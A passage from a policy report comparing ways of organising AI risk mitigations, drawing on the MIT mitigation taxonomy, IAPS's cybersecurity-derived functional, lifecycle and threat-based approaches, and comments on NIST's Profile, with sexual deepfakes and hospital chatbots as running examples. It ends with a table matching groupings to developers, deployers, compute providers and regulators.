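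The final version has four categories and 23 subcategories. Most of the deepfake measures have a natural place in it:

| Category | Measures | Share of the 831 | Example for sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Clean the training data; control who may use the product |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Assess the effects on society before release |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Let people report problems and seek redress |
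| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Filter requests and pictures |

Sixteen measures did not fit any category. Some of these, such as "safety culture", describe a condition of the whole organisation rather than a specific action a person can take.

The categories mostly describe kinds of work, so a chief executive can see which department would do what. On a web page about an earlier draft, MIT explains that the team tried to group measures that similar people would carry out, at a similar stage or through a similar process. The team also wanted to include as many measures as possible, which it admits made the taxonomy less coherent. Prosecution has no obvious category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their documents mainly concern companies that develop or deploy the most capable models, and contain less about regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities.

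The taxonomy also doesn't link risks to measures. Saeri and colleagues call this link a "critical next step", because many measures don't specify which risks they address. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly connect measures to risks, two do so by implication and four don't. The seven supply 539 of the 831 measures (65%), but documents in this field use inconsistent terms, so a reader can't simply merge their links into one table. "Red teaming", for example, can refer to different methods, and there is little agreement on who should do it.

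One of the seven, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) by Gipiškis and colleagues, contains 83 measures and proposes linking them to the sources of risk, according to Saeri and colleagues. This helps because a source is usually narrower than a risk. Sexual deepfakes, for example, could have separate entries for abusive training images, a feature that edits uploaded photographs, and the open release of an image model, and each would suggest a different measure. The EU's Code of Practice separates risks from their sources for much the same reason.

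None of this shows which measures work. Saeri and colleagues didn't assess effectiveness or cost, and they caution that a measure mentioned in many documents isn't necessarily important. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts how effective they thought various measures would be. Their answers are more useful for setting priorities than a count of mentions, but they are still opinions rather than records of harm prevented.

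### Why IAPS would start with functions

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues at IAPS (2023) borrowed three ways of organising measures from cybersecurity. They wanted developers to practise defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. To find missing layers, a developer needs a way to list its measures.

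A functional approach lists the kinds of activity an organisation must perform, such as NIST's govern, map, measure and manage. Its main strength is that it includes measures that belong to no particular stage or attacker. Clear responsibilities and protection against dishonest employees, for instance, help even against risks that nobody foresaw. But managers may find it hard to decide which activities matter most, or to tell whether those activities cover every threat.

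A lifecycle approach lists activities by stage. Ee and colleagues like it because it encourages developers to deal with safety early, instead of testing and patching at the end. But it can leave out measures that apply at every stage, and it concentrates on the developer's work, so it may miss what others do with the model.

A threat-based approach starts from the methods that attackers use. Ee and colleagues divide these into methods of attacking a model, such as tampering with its training, and methods of using a model to attack someone else. Existing databases mostly covered attacks on models, so the researchers recommended a new one for malicious uses, which would include sexual deepfakes. They also advised the new database's owners to consider limiting access, because a detailed catalogue of methods could help attackers. This approach doesn't cover accidents, so it wouldn't help a hospital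 deal with a false allergy.

Ee and colleagues recommend starting with the functional approach because it was the most detailed at the time. NIST had already published its framework, and other researchers had begun to adapt it to advanced models. There was no agreed lifecycle for such models, and the databases of threats were aimed at cybersecurity experts. This is a good practical reason, but it reflects the guidance available in 2023 and doesn't show that the functional approach leads to better decisions. Even that approach lacked detail, since AI had no equivalent of NIST's cybersecurity catalogue, which lists more than 1,000 specific controls.

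Ee and colleagues also applied the functional and lifecycle lists to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023. They found gaps in internal governance, in pre-deployment reviews that depend on the results of a risk assessment, and in monitoring and incident response after deployment. They were using the lists to check an existing plan, which is easier than using them to write one. A company could do the same with GovAI's tables by going through each category and asking what it has done there.

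None of GovAI's groupings corresponds to functions, because functions sort an organisation's work and GovAI was sorting risks. The two approaches can be combined, but the actions for a given risk are hard to find in the Profile, which shows the drawback of relying on functions alone.

### Who is able to act

A measure is useful only to someone who can carry it out. SIIA complained that the draft Profile gave developers and deployers the same tasks, including some that only one of them could do. In the final version, NIST kept the draft's warning that not every action applies to every actor, and left each organisation to work out which actions apply to it.

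The problem therefore remains in places such as MANAGE 3.2, where NIST lists deployment, operation and monitoring, and third parties as the relevant tasks. One action is to document a pre-trained model's training data, its possible biases and how long the training took. A hospital that buys a chatbot doesn't have this information. It can ask for it before signing a contract, and the actions on third parties give it some support for this. Writing the documentation and refusing to buy without it are separate measures for different organisations, and a good table would list both.

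If NIST also defined actors by their position in the value chain, as SIIA wanted, the label "monitoring" could mean that a developer watches for misuse across all customers and a hospital checks a sample of summaries. The tables would be longer, but each reader could skip the parts meant for someone else.

Openness can also limit a developer's power to apply a mitigation. NIST suggests terms of use as a measure against abusive images. The developer of an open model can write them but has no practical way to enforce them, because it can't withdraw access. Kangeter adds that later maintenance may depend on a scattered community of contributors and users, with no single team in charge. After release, most of the remaining measures are for app stores, social networks and the authorities to take.

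Some organisations have the authority to act but not the means. Murray and colleagues asked NIST to sort actions by how mature an organisation must be to take them, since many developers had no internal audit team or agreed limit on acceptable risk. They also wanted to separate actions anyone can take immediately, such as setting up a complaints form or hotline, from those that depend on unfinished technology, such as some watermarks. SIIA warned against committing to one imperfect provenance method before common standards exist. Its members would bear much of the cost of such a commitment, but the warning also makes sense for a small clinic, which could set up a complaints line but lacks the means to build a reliable watermark.

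### Which grouping suits which reader

The choice of grouping still rests mostly on argument. Murray and colleagues proposed their tables without testing them on the people who would use them. Saeri and colleagues compared several structures by how many measures fit each one, not by whether a manager could find the right measure. Uuk and colleagues asked about measures but not about ways of sorting risks. To test the groupings directly, researchers could give groups of similar managers the same incident but different tables, then compare how many workable measures each group found and how long it took.

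Until someone runs such a test, the best basis for choosing a grouping is what each reader controls. Murray and colleagues expected the lifecycle to suit developers and the triad to suit compute providers. They made no suggestion for deployers or regulators, for whom the actor grouping seems best, because a deployer works mainly through its staff, customers and suppliers, and a law has to specify who must obey it.

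| Reader | Most useful grouping | Why | What the reader will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lifecycle stage | It matches the order of the work and leads to a decision before release | Measures that apply throughout, such as protection against dishonest employees; what app stores and social networks could do |
| Deployer | Actor | It separates fraud, honest mistakes and problems with suppliers, which need different responses | Decisions made in training, which a deployer can influence only through its choice of supplier; harm to people who never use the product |
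| Compute provider | AI triad | It leads straight to the provider's own electricity and water use | Customers who rent its machines to run a harmful app; unusually large training runs |
| Regulator | Actor | It helps separate punishment for deliberate harm from duties to prevent mistakes | Measures that must come before an open release; companies that can help although they did nothing wrong |
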